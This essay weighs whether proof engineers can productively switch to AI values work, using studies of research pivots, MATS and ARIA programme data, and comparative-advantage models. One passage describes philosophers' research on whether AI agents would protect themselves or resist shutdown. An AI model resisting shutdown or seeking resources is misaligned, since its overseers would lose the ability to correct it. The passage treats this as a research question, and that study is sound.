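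Borjas and Doran sorted over 700,000 papers by American mathematicians into 73 fields, and labelled the ten most popular fields in the Soviet Union "Soviet-style". Before Soviet mathematicians arrived, Americans who had started in a Soviet-style field wrote 30 to 35 per cent of their later papers outside those fields. By 2005 the figure was about 50 per cent. Americans who had started elsewhere continued to write about 20 per cent of their papers in Soviet-style fields, so they did not shift toward those fields to learn from the new arrivals.

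Many researchers may leave a field even when moving sets them back. Borjas and Doran assume that a mathematician who had chosen a Soviet-style field was more productive there than she would have been elsewhere. She would then leave only if the net damage from the new competition exceeded what she would lose by moving. On that assumption, a large outflow is a sign that staying had become very unattractive.

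The most productive mathematicians moved least. The influx had less effect on first-ever moves out of Soviet-style fields as a mathematician's output rose, and none at about 3.5 papers a year, a rate that only the top 1 per cent reached. Borjas and Doran conclude that the best probably stayed because they gained most from having talented Soviet colleagues nearby, rather than because they had the most expertise to lose. Their evidence is that the delay before a first paper in a new field grew less for productive mathematicians than for others. Their explanation is plausible but not certain, because somebody who publishes every few months tends to have short delays of every kind, so a smaller increase in years could still be large relative to her usual pace. Still, if an excellent proof engineer stays in formal methods, that alone is weak evidence that she would do badly elsewhere.

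The usual gap between two Soviet-style papers was about 0.8 years. For mathematicians moving from Soviet-style to American-style fields, the average gap between their previous paper and their first in the new field was 2.3 years before the influx and 5.1 years after it. For moves in the opposite direction, it rose from 2.2 to 3.4 years.

The 5.1 years are counted from the author's previous paper, whether or not the author was already thinking of changing fields, so they don't measure retraining time. Borjas and Doran warn that causation may run either way. Retooling may delay the next paper, or a mathematician who has struggled to publish for several years may change fields as a result. When they compared mathematicians with their own usual pace and adjusted for experience and calendar year, entering a new field was associated with about 0.8 extra years between papers before the influx and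 2.1 after it. The increase may partly reflect many people trying to enter the same fields at once.

New mathematicians, who had no old field to leave, shifted away from Soviet-style fields more than established ones did. The share of American mathematicians' first papers in those fields fell from 32.0 per cent before 1992 to 25.1 per cent afterwards. Among those already publishing before the influx, the Soviet-style share of all papers fell only from 33.4 to 31.6 per cent. Part of the change among newcomers was a worldwide trend, but the American share still fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to other countries.

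### Paying scientists to change topic

Funders can also try to pay researchers to change topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, to estimate how scientists respond to money reserved for particular topics. He found that getting a scientist to work on even slightly different topics takes a substantial amount of expected funding, which is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. For example, a million-dollar grant with a one-in-five chance counts as 200,000 dollars. He concludes that the switching costs of science are large.

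That is the money needed to persuade people to move, which may differ from the value of the research lost when they do. A scientist may want compensation for giving up a question she loves, even if she would be good at the new one. Myers also found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. In mathematics, the most productive people had been the least likely to leave. The two findings are compatible, since competition drove the mathematicians out of their fields while money drew the medical researchers to new topics. A funder who reserves money for value extrapolation might therefore attract better people than departures from a crowded field would suggest, but would probably have to pay a lot even for small moves.

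### Rough transfer rates

If hits stand in for productivity, the pivot study gives two values for t, the transfer rate. Across all papers, the hit rate is 7.4 per cent for the smallest pivots and 2.2 per cent for the largest, a ratio of about 0.30. Within one person's work, the smallest pivots add 2.1 points to the 5 per cent baseline, making 7.1, and the largest subtract 1.8, making 3.2, a ratio of about 0.45.

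Hill and colleagues also estimate that when researchers publish in a broad field that is new to them (of 22 in total), the average pivot rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7. That corresponds to roughly a 40 per cent lower chance of a hit, or a t of 0.6. The estimate is indirect, because it combines the usual pivot of people who switch with the usual hit rate at that pivot.

If retraining takes no time, our engineer breaks even when values work is worth 1/t times as much as formal work. The last two columns of the table add two years without output, close to the adjusted delay Borjas and Doran found after the influx.

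| Basis for t | t | Break-even ratio, no retraining | Two years' retraining, ten years left | Two years' retraining, four years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest against smallest pivots, all papers | 0.30 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Largest against smallest pivots, same researcher | 0.45 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Publishing in a new broad field | 0.60 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

If values work is worth three times as much as formal work, the researcher should switch to it under two of the three estimates if she has ten years left, and under none of them if she has four. If values work is worth ten times as much, she should switch in every case in the table.

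One advantage of measuring t with a hit rate is that it compares each paper with others from the same field and year. Our engineer would not score lower merely because ethicists cite one another less than computer scientists do.

But a hit rate is a proportion of papers, and productivity also depends on how many papers there are. If our engineer's chance of a hit fell to 0.45 of its old level and she also wrote half as many papers, her output of hits would fall to about 0.22. Work that never appears in print matters too. If one counts the third of high-pivot preprints that remained unpublished, the ratio of 0.30 falls to about 0.20, and the break-even ratio rises to 5. (Hill and colleagues describe this adjustment as lowering the hit rate by two-thirds, but their own formula lowers it by one third.)

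Hits are also rare, so a researcher who writes ten sound, useful papers but no famous one scores zero, the same as one who writes ten bad papers. With average citations instead, the ratio of the largest pivots to the smallest is 0.45/1.30, or about 0.35. This is close to 0.30, which suggests that the choice of a top-5-per-cent threshold doesn't account for most of the gap.

### How much of this applies to proofs and ethics

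Citations are a poor measure of how much a researcher contributes to safety. If our engineer notices that a proposed definition of harm permits something terrible, and her colleagues quietly fix it, she may have done more good than a much-cited paper would, but nobody will cite her for it. Citations can also overstate a contribution, since an ethics paper can collect them from researchers who refute it. There is no obvious reason for these errors to cancel out, and an outsider's most useful contributions may be the kind that never appear in a paper.

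The pivot study also measures individual papers, whereas she is considering a career. It compares each paper with the researcher's previous three years of work, so after three years of publishing only on ethics, her new ethics papers would count as small pivots even if she were still much worse at ethics than at proofs. The penalty therefore mainly describes the early period after a move, while the rule for moving depends on her productivity after retraining.

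Suppose that instead of a period of no output, she works at 0.30 for three years and then settles at 0.8, an invented figure. Over ten years she averages 0.65, so values work needs to be worth only about 1.5 times as much as formal work. Over four years she averages about 0.43, and values work needs to be worth about 2.4 times as much. If she never got above 0.30, it would need to be worth 3.4 times as much however long she stayed. Whether people who change fields recover, and how fast, probably matters more to the decision than the size of the initial penalty, but comparing single papers cannot show whether or how fast they recover.

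The researchers behind most large pivots selected themselves. Many presumably had an idea they liked, a willing collaborator or some private reason to think they would manage. An engineer whose employer reassigns her to value extrapolation has none of these, so her transfer rate could well be lower than theirs. But some people leave a field because they are failing in it, which would make movers' results worse than an average researcher's would be.

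Patents offer a partial check, because companies often decide what their inventors work on. Among 1.8 million US patents, Hill and colleagues found that 8.0 per cent of those with the smallest pivots were hits, against 3.8 per cent of those with the largest. The ratio is about 0.48, compared with 0.30 for papers, so the drop is smaller for patents. These figures show no sign that assigned moves are disastrous, although companies presumably avoid assigning inventors to work far outside their expertise.

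The distance between fields is a more serious problem. Borjas and Doran measured how far apart mathematical fields are by how rarely they cite one another, and the median distance was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet a mathematician who leaves differential equations for another field still proves theorems, and other mathematicians still agree on whether the proofs work. Our engineer would have to give up both the proofs and the agreement when she started arguing about what people would want on reflection. A move within mathematics can add two years to the wait for the next paper, and a move from proofs to ethics could easily add more.

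Citations can also exaggerate distance. One of the pivot study's examples is a researcher who had modelled the concentration of urban crime and then wrote about forecasting the spread of COVID-19, a pivot of 0.95. Judging by the titles of the earlier papers, which include one on viral processes in networks, the researcher may have reused much of the mathematics. The measure is especially unreliable for the fields at issue here. Computer scientists publish heavily in conference proceedings, and databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal, so somebody who attends the same conference every year can appear to pivot. Hill and colleagues suspect this is part of the reason that distributed computing and computer hardware are among the few fields where larger pivots went with slightly more hits. A count of journals will also handle moral philosophy badly, because moral philosophers often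 write and cite books.

It might be better to compare the tasks people do in each job. *How General Is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010) describes German workers' occupations by their tasks. It finds that people tend to move to occupations with similar tasks, and that skills are more portable than earlier work had suggested. For our engineer, the question is which parts of the new job she already does. She is used to looking for a case that breaks a definition, but not to deciding which of two plausible moral principles should give way. Her transfer rate could be close to 1 for the first task and very low for the second, and a single t for "values work" would then depend mostly on how she divided her week between them.

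In *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, Gautheron (2023) followed 2,195 high-energy physicists as attention in their field shifted from particle colliders towards astrophysics. He compared the language of their abstracts from 2000–2009 with that from 2015–2019, and found that the effort of learning new material shaped where they moved. He distinguishes "conversion", applying existing knowledge to a new problem, from "displacement", replacing an old interest and leaving much of the old knowledge unused. Physicists whose collaborators gave them access to more varied expertise changed their interests more. The sample includes only people who were still publishing in high-energy physics at the end of the period, so it omits anyone who left for another discipline, such as philosophy, or for a job outside research.

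Our engineer might convert by starting with the rulebook for self-driving cars, then working on how to rank its rules, and only later on where the ranking should come from. She would still be producing proofs for much of that time. The rule for moving describes something closer to displacement, which few people would choose.

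## Who has moved between proof, machine learning and moral philosophy

Gautheron's physicists could follow their field from colliders to astrophysics and still be physicists. Many people who enter AI safety from other fields likewise change the problem they work on but keep their method. A proof engineer can go from verifying operating systems to verifying AI systems this way, but she would need a new method to train models or write moral philosophy.

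A rough way to tell which of the three fields a researcher is working in is to ask how a colleague would show that her latest work is wrong. She is still doing formal methods if the colleague would point to a step that the proof assistant Isabelle rejects, machine learning if he would show that her model does badly on new data, and moral philosophy if he would describe a case in which her principle gives a monstrous answer.

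The topic of the work is a worse guide. In 2018 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller, who work on automated reasoning, encoded an argument by the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth in Isabelle. Gewirth held that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts herself unless she grants all other agents a right to freedom and well-being. The topic is ethics, but Isabelle checked the steps, so this was only a change of problem. Isabelle cannot check whether Gewirth's premises are true, and philosophers still argue about them.

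The complaint that experts rarely switch is about switching methods. Nobody doubts that people who verify one kind of software can verify another, so a researcher who changes only her problem doesn't count against the complaint. Such a change still matters to anyone allocating research hours, because she probably keeps most of her productivity.

### Functional programmers at MIRI

Functional programming builds software out of mathematical functions. In a functional language such as Haskell, each part of a program has a type, for example "list of whole numbers", and the compiler rejects programs whose types don't fit together. Lean and Rocq extend this idea so that a type can state a theorem, and a program of that type is its proof. Functional programming is therefore close to proof engineering, although most functional programmers never write a proof.

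In November 2018 MIRI (2018) announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, one of the best-known Haskell programmers, who maintained many of the language's most widely used libraries. The announcement was also a recruitment pitch. MIRI thought that the building blocks of AI were not transparent enough and that somebody had to develop new foundations. It wrote much of its code in Haskell, considered functional programmers particularly well suited to the work, and said it could hire many of them. MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) also introduced James Payor, who had studied mathematics and computer science at MIT and spent three years at a software start-up.

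Kmett is the most prominent recruit but a weak example of switching, because he changed employers while keeping his method and working on nearly the same problem. He split his time between helping MIRI hire and developing a new programming language meant to make it easier to write complex programs with known desirable properties. He had started the language on his own before he joined, and MIRI said the project was independent of the institute's research directions and not part of its core research.

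Kmett mostly had to learn how to explain AI safety. About 16 months into the job, he wrote that he had attended some eight to ten of MIRI's workshops for computer scientists, partly for this reason. He had a reputation among functional programmers and didn't want to give them a wrong impression of MIRI. He also wrote that he had a lot of freedom to choose what to work on, so his case is weak evidence of whether he could have done other work. By the time of his interview for Serokell's *Functional Futures*, a programming podcast, he was head of software engineering at Groq, which makes AI chips.

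At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the research directions it had been hiring for had largely failed and that it would stop concentrating on them. It is hard to draw a lesson from this because MIRI had kept most of that research private. Outsiders cannot tell whether it had hired the wrong people or had good people working on ideas that didn't work.

### Proof researchers in the Safeguarded AI programme

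A larger and better-documented group works for ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme, led by Dalrymple, that set out to build the kind of system he and his colleagues had proposed. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA lists 22 projects on the programme's mathematical theory, with 25 named leaders. Judging by the titles, nearly all of these people are applying their existing methods to a new problem. Alex Kavvos of the University of Bristol, for example, leads a project called *Event Structures as World Models*. Computer scientists have used event structures for decades to describe which events in a program must come before others and which exclude one another. Using them to model the world around an AI system is new. Other projects do the same with string diagrams, Petri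 nets and type systems for programs that involve chance.

A few of the leaders had already added a second method. Alessandro Abate of Oxford and Mirco Giacobbe of Birmingham have worked on neural certificates, which combine training with proof. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence guarantees that a system behaves as required. It is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller halves a machine's distance from its target at every step. The square of the distance is then a certificate that the machine will settle at the target, because it is zero there, positive everywhere else, and falls to a quarter of its value at each step.

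Nobody can guess such a function for a complicated system. Researchers can instead train a neural network to propose one, and a checker then searches for a state in which the proposed function fails to fall. If the checker finds one, the researchers add it to the training data and try again. Abate, Giacobbe and two colleagues published a paper on this method in 2021, and Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, includes it in the reading list attached to the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. They had learned to train networks well before ARIA's programme existed. Their method still requires a proof, because a function that fails the check is worthless however well it did in training. Their work is therefore good evidence that proof experts can learn to use machine learning as a tool, but weaker evidence that they could become machine-learning researchers.

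The list also includes a philosopher, David Corfield, whose project is called *Philosophical Applied Category Theory*. Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the relations between them, and much of ARIA's theory work depends on it. Corfield came from the philosophy of mathematics, not ethics, and had written about category theory for years, so he hardly had to change fields.

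ARIA originally planned a machine-learning arm as well. It set aside £18 million for a non-profit team to develop the models the system would need, and offered to fund up to five groups for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. In November 2025 it cancelled the competition and moved the money into tools for modelling and proof. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had expected to choose none of the applicants, because he now thought that many of the capabilities would soon arrive by default. The competition might have produced a team with experience of both machine learning and proof. Its cancellation is little evidence about whether such a team could have worked, because Dalrymple had decided he no longer needed one.

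The people who entered in 2025 and 2026 moved even less far from their earlier work. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, began work on quantitative safety guarantees for AI in April 2025. These projects dealt with physical settings, and some required a good deal of learning. One team in the programme, led by the heads of a start-up called HASH, applied familiar methods to a new subject. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before building its mathematical models.

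ARIA then dropped the planned second round of such projects and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple handed over to Nora Ammann after almost three years and is now the programme's technical adviser (ARIA, 2026). The programme is funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Proof engineers were verifying security software long before anyone called it AI safety, so the programme seems to have moved towards them at least as much as they moved towards it.

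ARIA has not asked its proof researchers to work on values, although it needs somebody to. Part of the programme concerns how to elicit and combine the preferences of people affected by a specification. Ammann hopes that specifications will end up close to what affected publics "would endorse on reflection", an idea similar to Yudkowsky's example of Fred. ARIA sought separate teams for this work from the economic, social, legal and political sciences. Its cybersecurity call offers a platform where applicants who lack expertise in security, formal methods or AI can find partners who have it. The organisers evidently find it easier to assemble teams than to retrain people. They may be right that this is easier, but nobody has tested what their proof researchers would do if paid to study ethics.

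Stuart Armstrong comes closest to being a counterexample. He earned a doctorate in mathematics before turning to value extrapolation, which is roughly the move our engineer's employer has in mind for her. However, his background was in geometry, not verification, and much of his work on values is still mathematical.

### Philosophers in AI safety and at AI companies

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, brought in about a dozen academic philosophers for a seven-month fellowship on the risks of advanced AI. Most of them continued to do philosophy but applied it to a new problem. J. Dmitri Gallow, for example, used decision theory to examine the claim that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He found that rational agents with randomly chosen desires do lean towards certain choices, such as those that keep more options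 open, but this is only part of what the claim requires. He had to learn the arguments about AI risk, but he could use the methods he already knew.

Elliott Thornley, another of the fellows, went further by moving from theory to experiments. He worked on the shutdown problem, or how to design an AI system that pursues its goals competently but doesn't try to stop people from switching it off. His first papers consisted of theorems and arguments about preferences. He proposed that an agent should have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, but should still prefer to do well in a run of any given length. In 2024 he and four co-authors tested this by training simple agents to collect coins on a grid, reducing an agent's reward if it kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length at random while still collecting coins effectively.

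That is a change of method, since the agents could have failed to learn. But the change is small, because the grids were tiny, Thornley had collaborators, and the idea they tested came from decision theory. The philosophical training helped in defining exactly what "not minding being switched off" means, which a machine-learning engineer might well have got wrong.

Philosophers who work for AI companies differ in the same way. Iason Gabriel taught moral and political philosophy at Oxford before he joined DeepMind, and he still does political philosophy, now applied to AI. In a 2020 paper he argued that the main task in aligning AI is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, without first having to identify the true moral theory. Amanda Askell wrote a doctoral thesis on infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes that affect infinitely many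 people, and now works at Anthropic on training its models to have a good character. She co-wrote the company's 2022 paper on constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. She still needs to judge what a good answer would be, but she checks whether the training worked by observing how the model behaves.

Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who works on consciousness and agency in AI, is a more recent example. MATS is a fellowship that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Its research tracks for winter 2027, published in *Find your fit in AI safety research*, list Butlin as a mentor for both theory and empirical work, which consists of experiments on models.

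These cases are weak evidence that philosophers pick up machine learning more readily than proof experts pick up moral philosophy, plausibly because newcomers get quick feedback in machine learning but not in moral philosophy. A handful of prominent people can't establish this, and AI companies do not publish how many philosophers they employ or how many applied. The cases may also overrepresent successful moves, because philosophers who joined a company and went back to teaching after a year would be much harder to find than Askell.

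None of these philosophers took up a proof assistant. Thornley's theorems are ordinary mathematics of the kind decision theorists have long written on paper.

### Machine-learning engineers and training programmes

Training programmes ought to be the best source of numbers about machine-learning engineers, because they know where people came from and can ask where they went. MATS, which has published more than most, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024 and received 72 replies. Of those who replied, 49 per cent were working or interning on AI alignment or on keeping AI under human control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. In a later description of the programme, MATS says about 80 per cent of alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10 per cent have co-founded an organisation or research team.

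The survey's response rate was 46 per cent, so there were about 157 alumni in all. The share still in alignment would be about 36 per cent if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, and about 90 per cent if they had all stayed. The true share is probably well inside that range, though people who have left a field are presumably less likely to answer surveys about it.

Some of those who replied had moved away from alignment work. One was a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had found the programme slightly negative and felt out of place in AI safety afterwards. A former machine-learning engineer thought it plausible that staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder, would have made them a better engineer. A list of successful alumni leaves out these drawbacks of switching fields, which were reported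 here by people moving between closely related fields.

People entering AI safety mostly learn more machine learning. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who wanted deeper technical training, experience with large codebases, and "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions without constant guidance. The big AI companies also have jobs turning safety research into working products, which they tend to fill with their own engineers. These engineers enter AI safety by changing teams, so they would not appear in fellowship statistics.

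When MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025, 32 of 123 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs and 24 with giving them professional connections. Its employer figures are less useful because one table lists at least half of the respondents from every cohort at leading AI companies and more than 80 per cent at AI safety organisations, so many must be counted in both groups.

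Neither survey reports what field the alumni came from. The 2024 survey gives their highest degrees (40 per cent had a bachelor's, 40 per cent a master's and 20 per cent a doctorate), but a doctorate could be in machine learning, logic or ethics. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an analysis of applications, also gives degree levels but not fields. The share of applicants with doctorates appears to fall from 28 per cent in one cohort to 8 per cent in the next, but the categories for the later cohort add up to only 75 per cent, which may mean that many doctorates are missing from the data.

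That analysis does contain something close to an official guess at a transfer rate. For the summer 2026 programme, MATS scored applicants to its empirical track with this formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS scored technical execution by weighting machine-learning engineering at 50 per cent, software engineering at 30 per cent and mathematics at 20 per cent. Before applying the formula, it multiplied each applicant's research skills score by 1.0 if their experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, 0.85 if adjacent and 0.60 if distant.

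Suppose our proof engineer and a machine-learning engineer both apply, and the machine-learning engineer is the weaker researcher. The marks below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| | Proof engineer | Machine-learning engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills before the discount | 9 | 6 |
| Research skills after the discount | 5.4 | 6 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 2 | 9 |
| Software engineering | 8 | 8 |
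| Mathematics | 9 | 6 |
| Soft skills | 7 | 7 |
| Score | 5.6 | 6.9 |

Without the discount she would score 7.4 and beat him. Even if MATS called her experience adjacent, she would score 6.7 and narrowly lose. The 0.60 happens to equal the most favourable transfer rate in the pivot study, but it doesn't confirm that rate, because MATS chose the number to select people and the analysis gives no evidence that distant applicants do 60 per cent as well. The discount may still affect who moves. A programme that marks people down for distance will admit few from distant fields, and those few will be unusually strong, so their success would be a poor guide to how an ordinary proof engineer would do.

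Mentors' projects give the closest available figure for how many people in such programmes work on proofs or on values. For winter 2027, MATS lists 34 streams under empirical work and six under theory, each led by a mentor or team. Four of the six theory streams also appear under empirical work, so only two are purely theoretical. No stream has formal methods in its name. The nearest is probably the one led by Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise, computer scientists who have worked on models that prove their own answers correct. It is listed under both headings.

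Work on values is easier to find if the term is defined broadly. Nathan Lambert's stream is on character training, which shapes how a model tends to behave, and much iterative alignment is similar. An engineer can do this work without changing method, because somebody else can decide what good character is. Working out what people would want on reflection is a different kind of work, and MATS does not say how many of its fellows do it. Earlier cohorts leaned so heavily towards interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, that after its winter 2023–24 programme MATS planned to shift away from "such a large interpretability dominance".

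### The missing denominator

These cases show that people can move, and that most of those who do change their problem and keep their method. They don't show how often people move. ARIA's 25 theorists would be 5 per cent of a field of 500 people but 0.25 per cent of a field of 10,000. Even if we knew that one in twenty AI safety researchers had come from formal methods, the share of proof researchers who had left could be almost anything.

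Estimating how often researchers move between these fields requires a list of people selected without knowing who moved. One could take everybody who published at the main conferences on verification and proof assistants in 2018, the year of MIRI's recruitment drive, and find out what each of them was doing in 2025. This would mean reading their recent work and classifying it by method, since titles and journals are misleading. The list would have to include people who had since left research. For moral philosophers, staff lists would be a better source than conference papers, because philosophers write books. It would also help to ask people whether they had tried to move and failed.

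The list would need to be long if moves are rare. If 1 per cent of proof researchers change method, a list of 500 would include about five who had done so. If it included none, the true rate would probably be below 0.6 per cent, because a rate of 0.6 per cent would give only about a 5 per cent chance of finding nobody.

No survey of AI safety comes close to tracking who has moved between these fields. Arb Research counts people by what they work on now. MATS records degrees and later jobs, but does not publish earlier fields. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, but leaves many questions about them open. The fellowships could answer one of these with fairly little effort. MATS received 2,210 applications for its summer 2026 programme, each describing the applicant's background. It could report how many applicants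 came from formal methods or philosophy, how many of those it admitted, and what they were doing two years later. That would give a success rate for people who apply, but not the share of their former colleagues who ever consider applying.

Even a reliable count of movers would not show whether experts can move. The complaint is that they would do much worse in another field, but people may also stay put because they have a permanent job, a mortgage or a preference for proofs. Nothing like the influx of Soviet mathematicians has pushed proof engineers towards moral philosophy, so a low rate of switching would be unsurprising even if half of them would be good at it.

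## Comparative advantage and personal fit

A proof engineer who would be good at moral philosophy may still be more useful in formal methods, because it also matters who else could do each job. Suppose Ana, a proof engineer, would produce 9 units of useful work a year in formal methods and 3 in work on values. Ben, a philosopher trained in logic, would produce 6 and 5. The numbers are illustrative, and for now a unit of either kind of work is worth the same.

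### Ben's best job depends on Ana

Ana has an absolute advantage over Ben in formal methods, meaning that she produces more there than he does, and Ben has an absolute advantage over her in values work. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* follows the textbook definition, in which one person has a comparative advantage over another in producing something if she gives up less of whatever else she could produce. Ana gives up 3 units of formal work for each unit of values work, while Ben gives up only 1.2. Ben therefore has the comparative advantage in values work, although he would produce more in formal methods than in values work.

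If each field has one post, Ana should take the one in formal methods and Ben the one in value alignment. Together they then produce 9 + 5 = 14 units, compared with 3 + 6 = 9 if they swap.

Benjamin Todd applied comparative advantage to careers in 2018, in 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* He defines a person's "single-player advantage" as the job in which they would have the most impact, ignoring coordination with others. For Ben, that is formal methods. Their comparative advantage is the job in which they would have the most impact once coordination is taken into account, which for Ben is values work. Personal fit is how productive someone would be in a job over the long term, compared with the average of the other people likely to take it. If Ana is the only other candidate, Ben would be 67 per cent as productive as her in formal methods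 and 167 per cent as productive in values work, so he also fits values work better.

Todd's example shows that personal fit and comparative advantage can favour different jobs for the same person. Carlie would have 2 units of impact in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would have 1 or 4. If there is one post in each, Dave should do research, because their total impact is then 8 units rather than 6. Yet he is only 50 per cent as productive as Carlie in research, compared with 57 per cent in outreach.

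Todd says that research is Dave's comparative advantage, but by the textbook definition it is Carlie's, because she gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research and Dave gives up 4. The textbook definition compares these ratios, while Todd's compares differences in output, which are what matter when filling one post of each kind. Dave would produce 3 fewer units in research than in outreach, and Carlie would produce 5 fewer. 80,000 Hours says it is unsure how best to define these terms. Todd's definition is more useful for filling posts, and the two definitions agree for Ana and Ben.

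### What a ranking changes

Suppose a unit of values work is worth w units of formal work. With one post in each field, the two options are worth 9 + 5w and 6 + 3w units of formal work, and the first is larger for every positive w. A funder who thinks values work is ten times as important as formal work should therefore make the same two appointments as one who thinks it is a tenth as important.

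This holds only if each of them is the better candidate for one of the posts. If Ben produced only 2.5 units in values work, Ana would be better than him at both jobs. Putting Ana on proofs and Ben on values would then yield 9 + 2.5w, while the reverse would yield 6 + 3w, which is larger once w exceeds 6. At a w of 10, the totals are 34 and 36, so Ben should take the formal post even though he fits values work better (he produces 83 per cent of Ana's output there, against 67 per cent in formal methods). Agenda rankings can therefore matter even when the number of posts is fixed, but only if one person is better at both jobs and the ranking favours one agenda strongly enough.

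With no limit on posts, each of them can go where their own work is worth more. Ben, back at 5 units of values work, should move to it when 5w exceeds 6, or when w is above 1.2. Ana should move when 3w exceeds 9, or when w is above 3. These thresholds come from the rule for one person moving and assume no time is lost to retraining. If values work is worth twice as much as formal work, "values first" is good advice for Ben but bad advice for Ana.

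### When other people's abilities matter

According to 80,000 Hours, comparative advantage is most likely to matter when roles have diminishing returns or complement one another, people respond to one another's choices, and the available skills are a poor match for the group's needs.

The table illustrates the first condition, with w set to 1. In the first column of numbers, a second person in the same field adds nothing. The last two columns use formulas from Todd's appendix. One adds the square roots of the two fields' outputs, so each extra unit in a field is worth less than the one before. The other multiplies the outputs, so output in one field is worth nothing without output in the other. Numbers are comparable only within the same column.

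| Who works where | One post in each field | No limit on posts | Diminishing returns | Complementary roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on proofs, Ben on values | 14 | 14 | 5.2 | 45 |
| Ben on proofs, Ana on values | 9 | 9 | 4.2 | 18 |
| Both on proofs | 9 | 15 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Both on values | 5 | 8 | 2.8 | 0 |

Ben should do formal work only in the second column, where Ana's choice makes no difference to the value of his work.

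80,000 Hours suspects that comparative advantage matters less in large groups, where one more person barely changes the returns. A commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* (Melchin, 2018), an Effective Altruism Forum post, goes further and argues that people with the same altruistic goals don't need the concept and should each do whatever adds most at the margin. But if each field has only one job, the result depends on who chooses first. If Ben does, he takes the formal job, where he contributes 6 rather than 5, and Ana is left with values work, for a total of 9. If Ana chooses first, she takes the formal job and the total is 14. Marginal reasoning works for Ben only if he already knows what Ana will do.

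Ana may also refuse the formal post. If she takes a job at a bank instead and w is 1, Ben should take the formal post, since he produces 6 there and 5 in values work. He should choose values work only if w is above 1.2. People often turn down the job in which they would produce most, for reasons like Ana's. Heckman (2022), in lecture slides on Taber and Vejlin's study of job choices, reports that workers would have reversed a third of all choices between two jobs if they had cared only about wages. Anyone who plans to assign Ben to values work because they expect Ana to do the proofs should ask her first.

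A more basic difficulty is that people cannot work out their comparative advantage without knowing others' abilities, and they may not know them. To judge his personal fit, Ben only needs to know how he compares with others in each field. To work out his comparative advantage, he also needs to know what those others would produce in every job open to them. For ten people and ten posts, that means 100 numbers.

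Rough estimates are sometimes enough, though. Suppose w is 1 and Ben's output in values work is unknown. Putting Ana on proofs yields 9 plus whatever Ben produces, and the alternative yields 9, so Ben should get the values post if he produces anything at all there. If Ana's output in values work is the unknown instead, she should still do proofs unless it exceeds 8. This helps because output in values work is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate. More precision is needed when one field is weighted much more heavily than the other. When w is 10, Ben should get the values post only if he produces more than 2.7 there.

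Todd once made such a comparison. He and a colleague called Matt were both deciding whether to run 80,000 Hours or to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. They judged that Todd would run the organisation better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, though earning to give might have looked better for him if he had considered only his own options. They knew each other and were comparing the same two roles, whereas most people choosing between formal methods and value alignment don't know whom to compare themselves with.

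The condition about skills and needs is easiest to see with ten people and five posts in each field. If five people are better at proofs and five at values, everybody can take the job they are better at. If seven are better at proofs, two of them have to do values work. With w at 1, they should be the two whose output falls least when they switch. Ana and Ben both produce more in formal methods, but one of them has to do values work. It should be Ben, because he would produce 1 unit less there, while Ana would produce 6 less.

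### How people sort themselves

If pay reflected the value of the work, Ana and Ben could end up in the right jobs without anybody comparing them. The economist A. D. Roy studied this kind of sorting in a 1951 paper, *Some Thoughts on the Distribution of Earnings*. He considered two occupations, hunting rabbits and fishing, and wanted to know whether the people best suited to each would choose it (Williams, 2015, *Self-selection*). In the simplest version of his model, people know how much they would catch and what it would sell for, and they choose whichever occupation pays them more.

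Now suppose a unit of formal work sells for 1 and a unit of values work sells for w. If both Ana and Ben start in formal methods, values work is scarce and w rises. Ben moves once w passes 1.2, but Ana stays as long as w is below 3. Each can decide from the price without knowing anything about the other.

The best person for a job does not always choose it. Suppose again that Ben produces only 2.5 in values work. He moves when the price passes 2.4, while Ana still moves only at 3. At any price in between, Ben does the values work although Ana would do it better, because her proofs are worth more than her values work would be. Across a population, the outcome depends on how much each skill varies and how closely the two are correlated. If people differ far more in formal work than in values work, and those who are good at one are usually good at the other, the people who choose values work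 will tend to be below average at it. Roy (1951) assumed that the logarithms of skills follow a bell curve, but *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1990) shows that most of the model's main implications hold for a broader class of distributions.

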